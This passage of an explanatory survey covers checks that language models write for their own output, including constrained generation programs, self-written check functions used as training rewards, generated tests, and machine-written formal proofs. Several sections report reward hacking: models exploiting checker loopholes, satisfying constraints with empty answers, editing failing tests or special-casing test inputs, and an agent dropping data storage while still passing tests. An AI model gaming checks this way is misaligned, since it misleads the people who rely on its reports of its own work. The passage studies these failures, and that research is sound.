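| GPT-4o alone | 0.24 / 9.1 | 0.87 / 9.3 | 0.25 / 9.4 |
| DisCIPL, rejection sampling | 0.11 / 8.6 | 0.79 / 8.2 | 0.25 / 9.0 |
| DisCIPL, importance sampling | 0.87 / 5.3 | 0.80 / 6.3 | 0.38 / 5.7 |
| DisCIPL, sequential Monte Carlo | 0.81 / 5.7 | 0.88 / 7.5 | 0.42 / 6.4 |
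| o1 | 0.95 / 7.7 | 0.99 / 8.8 | 0.82 / 9.0 |

The models date from 2024 and include o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. The scores are useful for comparing the methods but do not show what current models can do.

Constraining the follower during generation helped much more on sentences than on paragraphs. For requests like the Glasgow one, rejection sampling, which checks only finished text, produced almost no valid sentences, while sequential Monte Carlo reached 0.81 and importance sampling 0.87. The follower could already write many of the paragraphs correctly, so rejection sampling worked nearly as well on them.

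The comparison with GPT-4o gives DisCIPL an advantage, because GPT-4o's score is for a single attempt, while DisCIPL chooses from up to 32 candidates. If GPT-4o had a 3% chance on every Glasgow-type request, 32 attempts and a correct check would give it a 62% chance of success. That estimate is probably too high, since some requests are harder than others, but the researchers did not test GPT-4o with repeated attempts and a check.

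MIT CSAIL's *New method enables small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks* reports that DisCIPL's reasoning was 40.1% shorter than that of the reasoning model o1 and cost 80.2% less. The article also says DisCIPL performed well against o1 on practical tasks such as itineraries, but o1 produced about twice as many valid answers to the puzzles.

Checking at the end worked better for some tasks. When a sentence only had to contain "have", "rising" and "the" somewhere, rejection sampling scored 0.78, compared with 0.53 for sequential Monte Carlo. For the itinerary, the scores were 0.70 and 0.30, though with only ten runs each.

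Part of the problem in the "rising" task was that the planner's programs tended to resample after every word. A candidate that has just used "rising" has a lower weight than one that has used a more common word, so resampling tends to remove the candidates that have made progress. A better program extends each candidate until a required word appears before resampling. The Glasgow program avoids the problem because every candidate reaches "Glasgow" at the same point.

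### The cost in fluency

On the sentence tasks, steering lowered fluency ratings from 9.0 for the follower alone to 5.7 with sequential Monte Carlo and 5.3 with importance sampling. But the ratings include invalid answers, so a model that ignores the conditions can still score high by writing a pleasant sentence.

Some of the loss in fluency comes from the conditions. On Glasgow-type requests, o1 met the conditions 98% of the time but scored only 6.5 for fluency, while sequential Monte Carlo scored 4.7. This difference of about two points is probably the fairest measure of how much steering reduces fluency, although o1 is also a far more capable writer than the follower.

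More candidates improve fluency because the software has more good beginnings to choose from. They add little to validity when the program already guarantees it.

### Errors in the planner's programs

According to Grand and colleagues, the planner's `check` methods closely matched the benchmark's own verifiers across the tasks. The rejection sampling results are consistent with this, since that method depends mostly on `check`. The researchers also tested the planner with access to an expert's program for the same type of task. On the "rising" sentences, rejection sampling scored 0.78 without the expert example and 0.73 with it. But on the puzzles, it scored 0.25 without the example and 0.40 with it, so some of the checks the planner wrote on its own for the puzzles may have been worse.

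The planner had more difficulty with `step`. With sequential Monte Carlo, access to an expert program raised the share of valid sentences from 0.81 to 0.94 and the share of valid puzzle answers from 0.42 to 0.70. For paragraphs of four sentences with 12 to 20 words each, the share rose from 0.65 to 0.98. In about a third of those cases, the planner's own program had still failed with an error after all the retries. Common causes were masks that ruled out every token and loops that never ended.

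Other mistakes produced no error message. In one task, the follower had to write exactly 102 characters. The planner's program stopped it at 102 but then forced a punctuation mark, which made 103. In another, a sentence had to end with "Oxford". The program converted each new word to lower case before comparing it with "Oxford", so it never found a match, and the follower kept writing until it reached the length limit.

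Generating more candidates cannot fix mistakes like these, because all of them run the same program. A correct `check` would detect that the text has 103 characters, but DisCIPL does not send this result back to the planner. Grand and colleagues suggest adding this feedback in future work.

### Later work with a stronger planner

McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, used a newer planner and partly closed this gap. They wanted a small model to practise particular grammar points, such as "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb, with people learning English. For each grammar point, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a program with a quick test for unfinished text and a strict test for the finished text. The quick test might look for "enjoy", and the strict one analyses the grammar to confirm that an "-ing" verb depends on it.

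These programs lower the weights of candidates that lack signs of the required grammar, so that resampling favors the others, rather than forcing any words. GPT-5.4 also read a trial output from each program and rewrote the program if that grammar was missing, up to five times. This check catches some mistakes that produce no error message, but it may miss those caused by GPT-5.4 misunderstanding the grammar point.

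In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to use between one and six grammar points in a reply. The average success rate rose from 49.2% with one candidate to 78.1% with 32. The best earlier method, which required training separate classifiers, reached 69.1%. Fluency fell only slightly, with the rating for grammatical correctness going from 4.56 to 4.50. However, the researchers had repaired common coding errors automatically and revised the programs for eight of the 29 grammar points by hand.

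The team then had GPT-5.4 write programs for all 1,222 points in a standard list of English grammar. After automatic repairs, they excluded only four. But the programs that ran did not always steer the text well. With 16 candidates, Llama used the required grammar in 88.7% of cases at the lowest level and 72.2% at upper-intermediate level. GPT-5.4 reached 95.4% and 96.6% at those levels when it wrote the replies itself.

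In the DisCIPL sentence tests, the steered follower did much better than its planner, whereas here it did worse. The tasks differ in that using a grammatical form is easier for a large model than placing a word at an exact position. For language learning, the remaining advantages are that the small model can run on a learner's device and that a teacher can read and correct the programs. Speed limits how much extra candidates can close the gap. With 32 candidates, Llama 3.1 8B produced only 60 words a minute, slightly below the 70 to 90 that language learners typically read.

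## Check functions a model writes to select its own training data

A DisCIPL program has to run every time the follower writes something. A check function can also run earlier, to select the responses a model learns from. If the training succeeds, the model tends to follow the rule without a check running when people use it, but nothing stops the responses that still break the rule.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, called AutoIF, in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*. They wanted to teach models to follow instructions that code can check, such as a word limit or a banned letter, without paying people to write the training data. Their employer, Alibaba, used AutoIF to train its Qwen2 models.

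### How AutoIF filters its data

People write a small set of seed instructions, and a model turns them into many new ones. For each new instruction, such as "Answer in exactly three sentences", the model writes several check functions, along with test cases, which are sample responses labelled true or false.

Imagine that the model writes five functions. Four of them split the response at full stops and count the pieces, so they count "Dr. Lee called." as two sentences and overlook any sentence that ends in an exclamation mark. Only the fifth handles these cases correctly. The data then goes through these filters:

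1. Every function must compile. All five do.
2. Each test case must get the expected verdict from more than half of the functions. "It rained. We stayed in. We read." passes easily. "Dr. Lee called. She was late. We left." also has three sentences, but only one function in five agrees, so AutoIF throws out a correct test case.
3. Each function must give the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases. All five do, because most of the cases are simple. AutoIF drops any instruction left without a function or a test case.
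4. The model reads each function and writes the instruction it appears to check. A small language model compares this with the original, and AutoIF drops the instruction if the two contradict each other, which happens about 15% of the time. Here they match, because the purpose of the faulty code is obvious.
5. AutoIF attaches the instruction to 16 real user questions, and the model writes eight responses to each. A response must satisfy more than half of the functions. If the question is "Who was Dr. Seuss?", a two-sentence answer that mentions "Dr. Seuss" once satisfies four of the five and passes. A correct three-sentence answer that mentions him once satisfies only one and fails.
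6. The model scores how well each response answers the question, and AutoIF drops scores below 8 out of 10. This removes impossible combinations, such as a news article in two words. The two-sentence answer would probably survive, since the scoring prompt asks mainly whether the response is relevant.

Majority agreement removes errors that only a few functions make, but when most of the functions share an error, it keeps the error and removes the evidence against it. *SBCO* (2026), a method for planning agents, avoids this by comparing each model-written check with a small set of cases that already have correct labels. It keeps a check only if at least 80% of the check's positive verdicts are right and the check finds at least 55% of the actual positives.

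The three-sentence bug is invented, but one of the examples that Dong and colleagues print has a worse one. The instruction asks for a five-line verse that rhymes AABBA. The function compares only the last character of each line, and it wrongly requires the first three to match and the last two to match. It accepted a poem whose lines end in "bright", "might", "false", "horse" and "course" because the first three lines end in commas and the other two in full stops.

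### What the filters contribute

AutoIF can train the model to imitate the surviving responses. It also builds pairs, each with one response that passes most of the check functions and one that fails them all, and trains the model to prefer the better one. In the most effective version, the model being trained writes new responses and the functions sort them into pairs. With Qwen2-72B as the author, the filters reduced 123,000 items to about 10,000 examples and 4,000 pairs.

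Dong and colleagues tested the resulting models on IFEval, which has 25 types of instruction that code can check, and FollowBench, which includes open-ended instructions and uses GPT-4 as a judge. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, trained on its own data, improved from 80.4% to 82.3% on IFEval and from 62.9% to 67.5% on FollowBench. Llama-3-70B-Instruct made similar gains.

Training a 7B model on the larger Qwen model's data raised its IFEval score from 43.6% to 46.6%. Removing the cross-checks between functions and test cases lowered the score by 1.6 points, removing the relevance scores lowered it by 1.4, and removing the back-translation lowered it by 0.8. Removing all the filters lowered it by 2.2 points, most of the 3.0-point gain.

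Which model wrote the checks mattered more. When GPT-4 wrote the data, the same 7B model reached 59.5% on IFEval. But it scored 55.7% on FollowBench, slightly less than the 56.6% it reached with Qwen's data, so it improved mostly at following the kind of instruction that code can check.

### Constraints the model has not practised

More recent systems use the check functions as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, the functions score them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a large Qwen3 model to write 14,000 prompts, each with several constraints, and a Python function to check each constraint.

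A model trained this way might learn to follow only the constraints in its training data. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench to test this, using 58 constraints that are not in IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Many models at the time scored above 80% on IFEval, but leading ones such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. People curated the constraints and functions in this study, so it tests the training method and provides little evidence about checks written by models.

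Pyatkin and colleagues trained the 8B Tülu 3 model on the IFEval constraints and 29 new ones. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%. On IFBench, which tests constraints the model had not trained on, its score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, so it still failed more than half of the prompts.

They also compared reinforcement learning with AutoIF's method, training on preference pairs, using the same prompts and functions. Reinforcement learning scored 89.7% on IFEval, compared with 79.7% for preference training. On IFBench, the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%. Reinforcement learning's advantage in this comparison was almost entirely on familiar constraints.

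Models that practised up to five or six constraints at once did better than those that practised fewer, even though the test prompts contain at most three. The range of numbers in the constraints also matters. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than models whose training covered the test range.

Music provides similar evidence. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026), a model trained with rewards based on code checks satisfied 59.5% of requests that combined constraints not paired in its training, compared with 19.5% for the best model without this training. On requests with values not seen in training, such as new time signatures and lengths, the figures were 30.0% and 16.0%.

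### Training a coder and a test writer together

In AutoIF, the check functions stay the same while the model improves. CURE, from *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also trains the model that writes the checks. One model wrote both the programs and the tests for them, and each training problem came with trusted tests but no trusted solution.

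For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the software runs every program on every test. Programs that pass all the trusted tests count as correct. If one of the model's tests accepts every correct program, its reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects. If it rejects any correct program, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs it accepts.

Suppose six programs are correct and ten are wrong. A test that accepts all six correct programs and rejects eight of the wrong ones scores 8. A test that accepts everything scores 0, so permissiveness isn't rewarded. A test that rejects a correct program and accepts three wrong ones scores −3. Wrong programs passed valid tests 36.5% of the time under this full reward, and 42.2% of the time under a simpler reward that depended only on whether the correct programs passed.

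Training raised the accuracy of the 7B and 14B models' tests by 37.8 percentage points on average, and the accuracy of their programs by 5.3. Wang and colleagues then used tests written by a trained 4B model as the rewards for a different 14B model. The 14B model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests, although training the 4B model had required trusted tests.

Training one model both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions creates a new way to cheat. *V1* (2026), which trains a model this way, warns that the model can earn reward by producing solutions that are easy to recognise as wrong.

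### Learning the gaps of a checker

The main objection to all these methods is that training rewards whatever the checker accepts. A faulty filter in a chess game lets an illegal move through when the model happens to propose one, but training with a faulty reward makes the model propose such moves more often. In the three-sentence example, four of the five functions ignore exclamation marks, so a model could learn to write long answers full of them.

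In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. If a checker accepts wrong responses with probability *a* and rejects correct ones with probability *b*, correct responses earn an average reward of 1 − *b* and wrong ones earn *a*, a difference of 1 − *a* − *b*. If the errors are random, the model can still learn as long as this difference is positive, but it learns more slowly.

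Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, so the shares of correct and reversed rewards differed by only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

Checker errors do much more harm when a model can trigger them deliberately. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rewarded wrong answers if they contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a similar loophole worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

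A model can also learn the wrong thing from a correct checker, because the constraint is only part of the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that DeepSeek V4 Pro normally answered well. When told to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full marks from the checker. Judge models gave this reply 2.0 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for DeepSeek's answer without the constraint.

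Across five small model setups, Yoon and colleagues found that training on checks alone raised the rate of satisfied constraints from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered the average quality of the answers from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

### Rewarding the answer as well as the constraint

The most common remedy is to add a judgement of the whole response. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, which is trained to predict what people prefer. A response that satisfied a constraint received a bonus if the reward model scored it highly and a penalty otherwise. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, measures the general quality of answers.

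| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Check functions only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Check functions and reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The reward model restored most of the quality but eliminated about three-quarters of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. Some of that gain had probably come from responses that neglected the request.

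Another option is to divide the constraints between code and a judge. In *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen model writes functions to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model judges constraints such as style. The researchers read the functions and found almost no errors, probably because the rules were so simple. Training this way raised an earlier version of Tülu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2. A second model improved on IFEval but fell from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval 2, so Tülu's large gain in quality may be partly due to its low starting score.

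Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, had a judge model check whether each response fulfilled the purpose of the request. To measure cheating, they also wrote trap instructions. In one, the model must write a blog title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`, and it fails if it simply returns `<<title>>`. When only scripts checked the responses, the trained model fell for up to 65.7% of the traps. With the judge, the reported rate was 7.6%. The traps never affect the reward, so the model can't learn to avoid them.

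Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, protects quality without a judge. It measures how probable a response is under the original model when the request is given without the constraint. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would be a very improbable answer to most questions. A response that satisfies at least one constraint gets a bonus if its probability lies between those of two answers from the original model, one written with the constraint and one without. A response more probable than both answers gets no bonus, because rewarding probability directly had trained a model to repeat itself at great length.

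CALIF raised the rate of satisfied constraints from 27.0% to 34.6%, less than half the gain from checks alone, while quality stayed at about 4.6. It also improved 40 of 45 results on benchmarks that evaluate responses more broadly, while checks alone improved 14.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes learning only from failures, on the grounds that failing a check is good evidence of an error while passing proves little. This is reasonable for simple checks carefully written by people, but riskier with model-written checks, which can reject good work. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of model-written tests for software repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution.

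## Tests and proofs a model writes for its own programs

Check functions used in training shape a model before anyone uses it. A coding model can also write tests for each new program it produces, and software can keep any program that fails them from reaching users.

### Choosing among programs by agreement

The simplest test is an input with its expected output, such as `square(3) == 9`. A model that writes such tests sometimes gets the expected output wrong, so rejecting every program that fails a test would discard correct programs. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by looking for agreement between many programs and many tests.

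In the main experiments of "CodeT: Code Generation with Generated Tests", one of OpenAI's Codex models writes 100 programs for a problem and, in separate calls, a set of tests. Software runs every program on every test and groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The software then picks any program from the highest-scoring group.

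Suppose the task is to return the square of a number. The model writes three programs. Two of them correctly compute *n* × *n*, and the third computes 2*n* by mistake. The model also writes five tests, and the last two are wrong:

| Test | *n* × *n* (two programs) | 2*n* (one program) |
|---|---|---|
| `square(0) == 0` | pass | pass |
| `square(2) == 4` | pass | pass |
| `square(3) == 9` | pass | fail |
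| `square(3) == 6` | fail | pass |
| `square(1) == 2` | fail | pass |

The doubling program passes four tests and the two correct programs each pass three, so counting tests alone would pick the wrong program. The correct group scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the doubling program scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT picks a correct program.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, a randomly chosen program from the strongest Codex model was right 47.0% of the time. Choosing by score raised this to 65.8%. Grouping programs that gave the same outputs and taking the largest group, which ignores the expected outputs in the tests, reached 55.1%, so the expected outputs probably account for more than half of the gain. At least one of the 100 programs was right for 92.1% of the problems, so better selection could still raise accuracy. On much harder competition problems, choosing by score raised accuracy only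 from 0.7% to 2.1%.

The method assumes that the model's programs and tests are independent samples and that wrong programs rarely agree. If two of the three programs had doubled the number, their group would have scored 2 × 4 = 8, and the one correct program would have scored 3. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard tests that look invalid and depends on the same assumption.

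### Tests that are themselves programs

To write a test's expected output, a model has to solve that case without running any code. This limits it to simple cases, and each test it adds raises the chance that at least one expected output is wrong.

*HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write test code instead. (A harness in software testing is code that feeds inputs to a program and examines the results, not the harness around an agent.) The model writes one or more functions that generate inputs and a function called `check_output` that examines what the program returns. For a sorting program, the generator makes random lists, and `check_output` confirms that the result is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, so the model never has to sort a list itself. For other problems, `check_output` can compare the result with that of a slow but simple solution.

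One `check_output` function can serve any number of inputs. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of tests, models that wrote expected outputs produced many more invalid tests and found fewer bugs, while the share of bugs found by models that wrote test code rose or stayed the same. But a mistake in `check_output` can affect the check on every input.

Asking an existing model for test code did not work reliably. In programs written for problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website, Qwen3-32B found 67.1% of the bugs by writing expected outputs but only 54.8% by writing test code. The researchers therefore trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to write test code. They first trained it to imitate successful test code from Qwen3-32B, then used reinforcement learning on about 12,000 problems, each with a correct program and a buggy one.

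Test code earns a reward of 1 if the correct program passes and the buggy one fails. Otherwise, it earns 0.1 if its inputs are valid and at least one makes the two programs give different outputs, which means the generator worked but the checker didn't. Anything else earns 0. The model can't earn the full reward by writing tests that reject everything, because the correct program has to pass.

The table shows the percentage of buggy programs that each model exposed with tests that the correct program passed.

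| Model and type of test | MBPP+Fix | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, expected outputs | 49.3 | 54.8 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, test code | 68.6 | 55.1 | 54.8 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, expected outputs | 72.7 | 65.1 | 72.2 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, test code | 74.1 | 69.9 | 74.4 |

Training mattered more than the type of test. The small model beat the large one with either type, and after training, test code was ahead by 1.4 to 4.8 points.

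The bugs in the table came from a weak model that had also supplied bugs for the training. Bugs from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model whose bugs were not used in training, were harder to find. Test code exposed 37.2% of them on LiveCodeBench and 37.9% on Codeforces, compared with 33.3% and 32.4% for expected outputs. The test code also wrongly rejected the correct program in 17.7% of cases on LiveCodeBench and 26.8% on Codeforces.

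Imperfect tests still help when they are used only to rank programs. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write eight programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, then chose the one that passed the most tests written by the trained 4B model. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 69.5%. But training the 4B model requires a correct program for every problem, whereas CURE, which trains a coder and a tester together, requires only trusted tests.

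### Whether agents benefit from their own tests

In these experiments, software uses the tests to select a program. Coding agents usually work less formally. They write a test file in the middle of a task, run it, and decide for themselves what to do about the result.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Six leading models from late 2025 varied widely in how often they wrote new test files, and this had little relation to how many problems they solved. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most problems, 74.4%, and wrote test files for 83.6%.

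Models differ in many ways besides the tests they write, so comparing them can't show what the tests contribute. To measure that, the researchers changed the instructions for four models and reran the same 500 problems.

| Model | New instruction | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
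| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in problems solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 followed the new instruction on nearly every problem, and its total did not change. The 27 problems it newly solved were offset by 27 that it had solved before and now failed.

The tests may still be useful. Each model attempted each problem only once under each instruction, and the results for Kimi are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. Agents told not to write test files could still run the project's existing tests or try a line of code at the command line.

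The content of the test files may also explain why they made so little difference. In all five models that wrote enough of them to study, print statements outnumbered assertions, which check a condition and report an error if it is false. On problems that it solved with the help of test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and five assertions. The agents were largely using the files to see what the code did. The harness also let an agent submit a program that failed the agent's own assertions, so these tests constrained the agents only weakly.

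In *TDD-Agent* (2026), the agent writes the tests first, then the program, and then runs the tests on the program. If a test fails, the agent may revise the program, the test or both. Allowing it to revise tests is sensible when many of them are wrong, but it also means that a test constrains the agent only as long as the agent accepts it.

### Mistakes shared by a program and its tests

Suppose a shop offers a discount on "orders over $100", and a model takes this to include an order of exactly $100. The model writes a program that gives the discount at $100 and a test that checks that it does. The program passes, and it would also pass more tests based on the same reading.

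Such shared mistakes can make a passing result much less reliable. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 20 are wrong. Ten of the 20 contain a misreading that the tests share, so all ten pass. The tests catch 90% of the other ten, so one passes. If the tests never reject a correct program, 91 programs pass and 11 of them are wrong, or about 12%. If the tests had caught 90% of all 20 wrong programs, only two of the 82 passing programs would have been wrong, or about 2.4%.

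Let *w* be the share of programs that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong programs whose mistake the tests repeat, and *c* the share of the other wrong programs that the tests catch. The share of wrong programs that pass is *m* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*), and wrong programs make up *wm* / (1 − *w* + *wm*) of those accepted. In the example, raising *c* from 90% to 100% lowers the share of accepted programs that are wrong only from 12.1% to 11.1%, while halving *s* instead lowers it to 7.5%. So once tests are reasonably good, making their mistakes different from the program's helps more than writing more tests.

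The numbers in this example are invented, but there is evidence that even programs written by different people don't fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program, working separately from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence system. The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would produce. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers had made similar mistakes in handling them.

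Knight and Leveson studied systems that run several versions of a program and take a majority vote, which is close to what CodeT does. Two outputs from one language model come from the same training, so they have more in common than two students' work, and their mistakes probably coincide more often.

### Exposing shared mistakes

One remedy is to have a different model write the tests, preferably from the original request and without seeing the program. In the experiment with eight programs per problem, tests from a trained 4B model improved the work of a 32B model, so the model that writes the tests does not need to be the better programmer. But both models belong to the Qwen3 family, and Knight and Leveson's results suggest that using a different author removes only some of the shared mistakes. If the request is ambiguous, two models may well misread it in the same way.

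Another approach, mutation testing, measures how well the tests catch bugs. Software plants small bugs in the program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy. In the discount program, it might change "at least $100" to "more than $100". If the tests only try orders of $50 and $200, they pass on both versions, because none of them tries an order of exactly $100. The usual score is the share of planted bugs that make at least one test fail, leaving out changes that don't affect the program's behavior.

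*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by abandoning the requirement to store data. The result still passed the tests. Mutation testing might have caught this. A tester could have deleted the code that saves data beforehand and, if every test still passed, added a check that saved data can be read back.

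Mutation testing finds untested behaviour, but it doesn't check whether the expected results are right. In the discount example, it would lead the model to add a test at exactly $100, and the model would again expect a discount. The tests could then catch every planted bug and still enforce the model's misreading.

To catch a misreading, someone has to compare the program with what the person who requested it wanted, and that person may not read code. Literate programming, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed in 1984, presents a program as an explanation for human readers with the code set into it. A model can write such an explanation quickly. A shop owner who reads "orders of $100 or more receive the discount" can object at once if that isn't the rule they wanted.

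A model's written account of its code helps only if it matches the code. Verifiable literate programming aims to let software check this match, for example by attaching a test or a formal property to each statement in the account. Without such a check, a model could describe the rule correctly and implement a different one. AutoIF uses a weaker form of this idea by translating check functions back into instructions, which can miss small faults.

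All of these remedies require the tests to stay fixed, but an agent with write access to its tests can edit a failing test instead of fixing its program, and models sometimes do this. They also sometimes special-case the tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The harness can prevent the editing by keeping the accepted tests where the agent cannot change them. Special-casing is harder to prevent, but tests that the agent has never seen make it much less useful.

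### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Unlike a set of tests, a proof can cover every input that its specification allows. The model writes the proof, and a small program called a kernel checks each step. The kernel rejects a proof that contains a mistake, so nobody has to trust the model or read the proof. Such proofs used to take experts years to write, which made them impractical for most software.

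Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library many generated inputs and checks for crashes.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic spent a few weeks turning 239 existing fuzz tests into formal proofs. For each test, the property to prove was that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the Rocq proof system checked them. OpenNET's Russian report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации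 существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts their total length at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions.

OpenNET reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of these bugs, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a region of memory. In those cases, a proof can hold only for the repaired code.

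The proofs are about compiled programs, the instructions that a processor runs, rather than source code. Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a proof about source code holds in practice only if the compiler translates the code correctly, and compilers have many bugs. A proof about the compiled program does not depend on the compiler being correct, and one description of the processor can serve for programs in many languages.

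The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors with a fixed amount of memory, so it does not automatically apply to the versions most people run. It also covers only the parts of a library that the fuzz tests call. It depends on formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux, which, as Keles points out, people still have to validate. Some programs remain unproved, and Anthropic is publishing specifications for them.

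The largest limitation of testing only for crashes is probably that most wrong results don't cause one. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could pass a fuzz test unless the test included an assertion about the picture. OpenNET mentions a stronger result, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib conforms to the published standard.

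The specifications came from existing tests, so Claude could not make its task easier by choosing a weaker property. A model that writes the program, the specification and the proof can do so unless someone adds a check to prevent it.

### Proofs of too little

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a verifier can leave unchecked when it approves a program. The study repeated an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny program can include `ensures` clauses that state what must be true of the result, and the verifier tries to prove them.

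The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for HumanEval. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, so they made no general statement about the result, and the verifier had established only more basic facts, such as that the program always finishes. Another 3.4% had a clause that did not refer to any property defined in the specification, though some of those clauses may still have been meaningful. The remaining 1.9% had a clause that referred to such a property.

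The researchers blame the figure people report, not the method. The method's instructions include an example with no `ensures` clause. The example puts its expected results in statements that Dafny checks when the program runs but does not try to prove, and Claude copied this pattern. It would be a serious mistake to read "99.1% verified" as "99.1% proved correct".

A specification can also be too weak. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program has to return the largest number in a list. The specification defines a property called `MaxCorrect` but requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, so the proof holds even though the program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

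An adequate specification requires that no number in the list be larger than the result and that the result be in the list. The first condition alone would allow a program to return a billion for that list, and the second alone would allow it to return 3.

Specifications that sound complete can have similar gaps. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. Testing could never establish this essential property for all data. But the property alone doesn't guarantee compression, since a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it.

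A specification can also be empty because no input can meet its precondition, the condition an input must satisfy for the specification to apply. Many proofs show that "for every input *x*, if *P*(*x*) then *Q*(*x*)", where *P* is the precondition and *Q* describes the result. If *P* is never true, this statement is true whatever the program does. For example, a model could write a precondition that requires a payment to be both under $100 and over $500, and then prove anything about the payments that meet it.

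Preconditions that exclude only a few inputs are harder to notice. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for programs with proofs, *k* may be as large as the number of different values in a list, but a model wrote a precondition that required *k* to be strictly smaller. A proof under that precondition would not cover the case where the two are equal, and programs often fail at such boundaries.

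### Checking the specification itself

Vempaty and colleagues added a check to their system, VCG, in which one agent writes the specification, another writes the program and a third directs the proof. The check rejects a program unless at least one `ensures` clause mentions a property defined in the specification. It takes less than ten milliseconds but matches only names, so it would accept the faulty `MaxCorrect`, or a property defined as always true.

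Programs that passed this check could still be wrong. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a harder set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications are one likely cause, but faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures.

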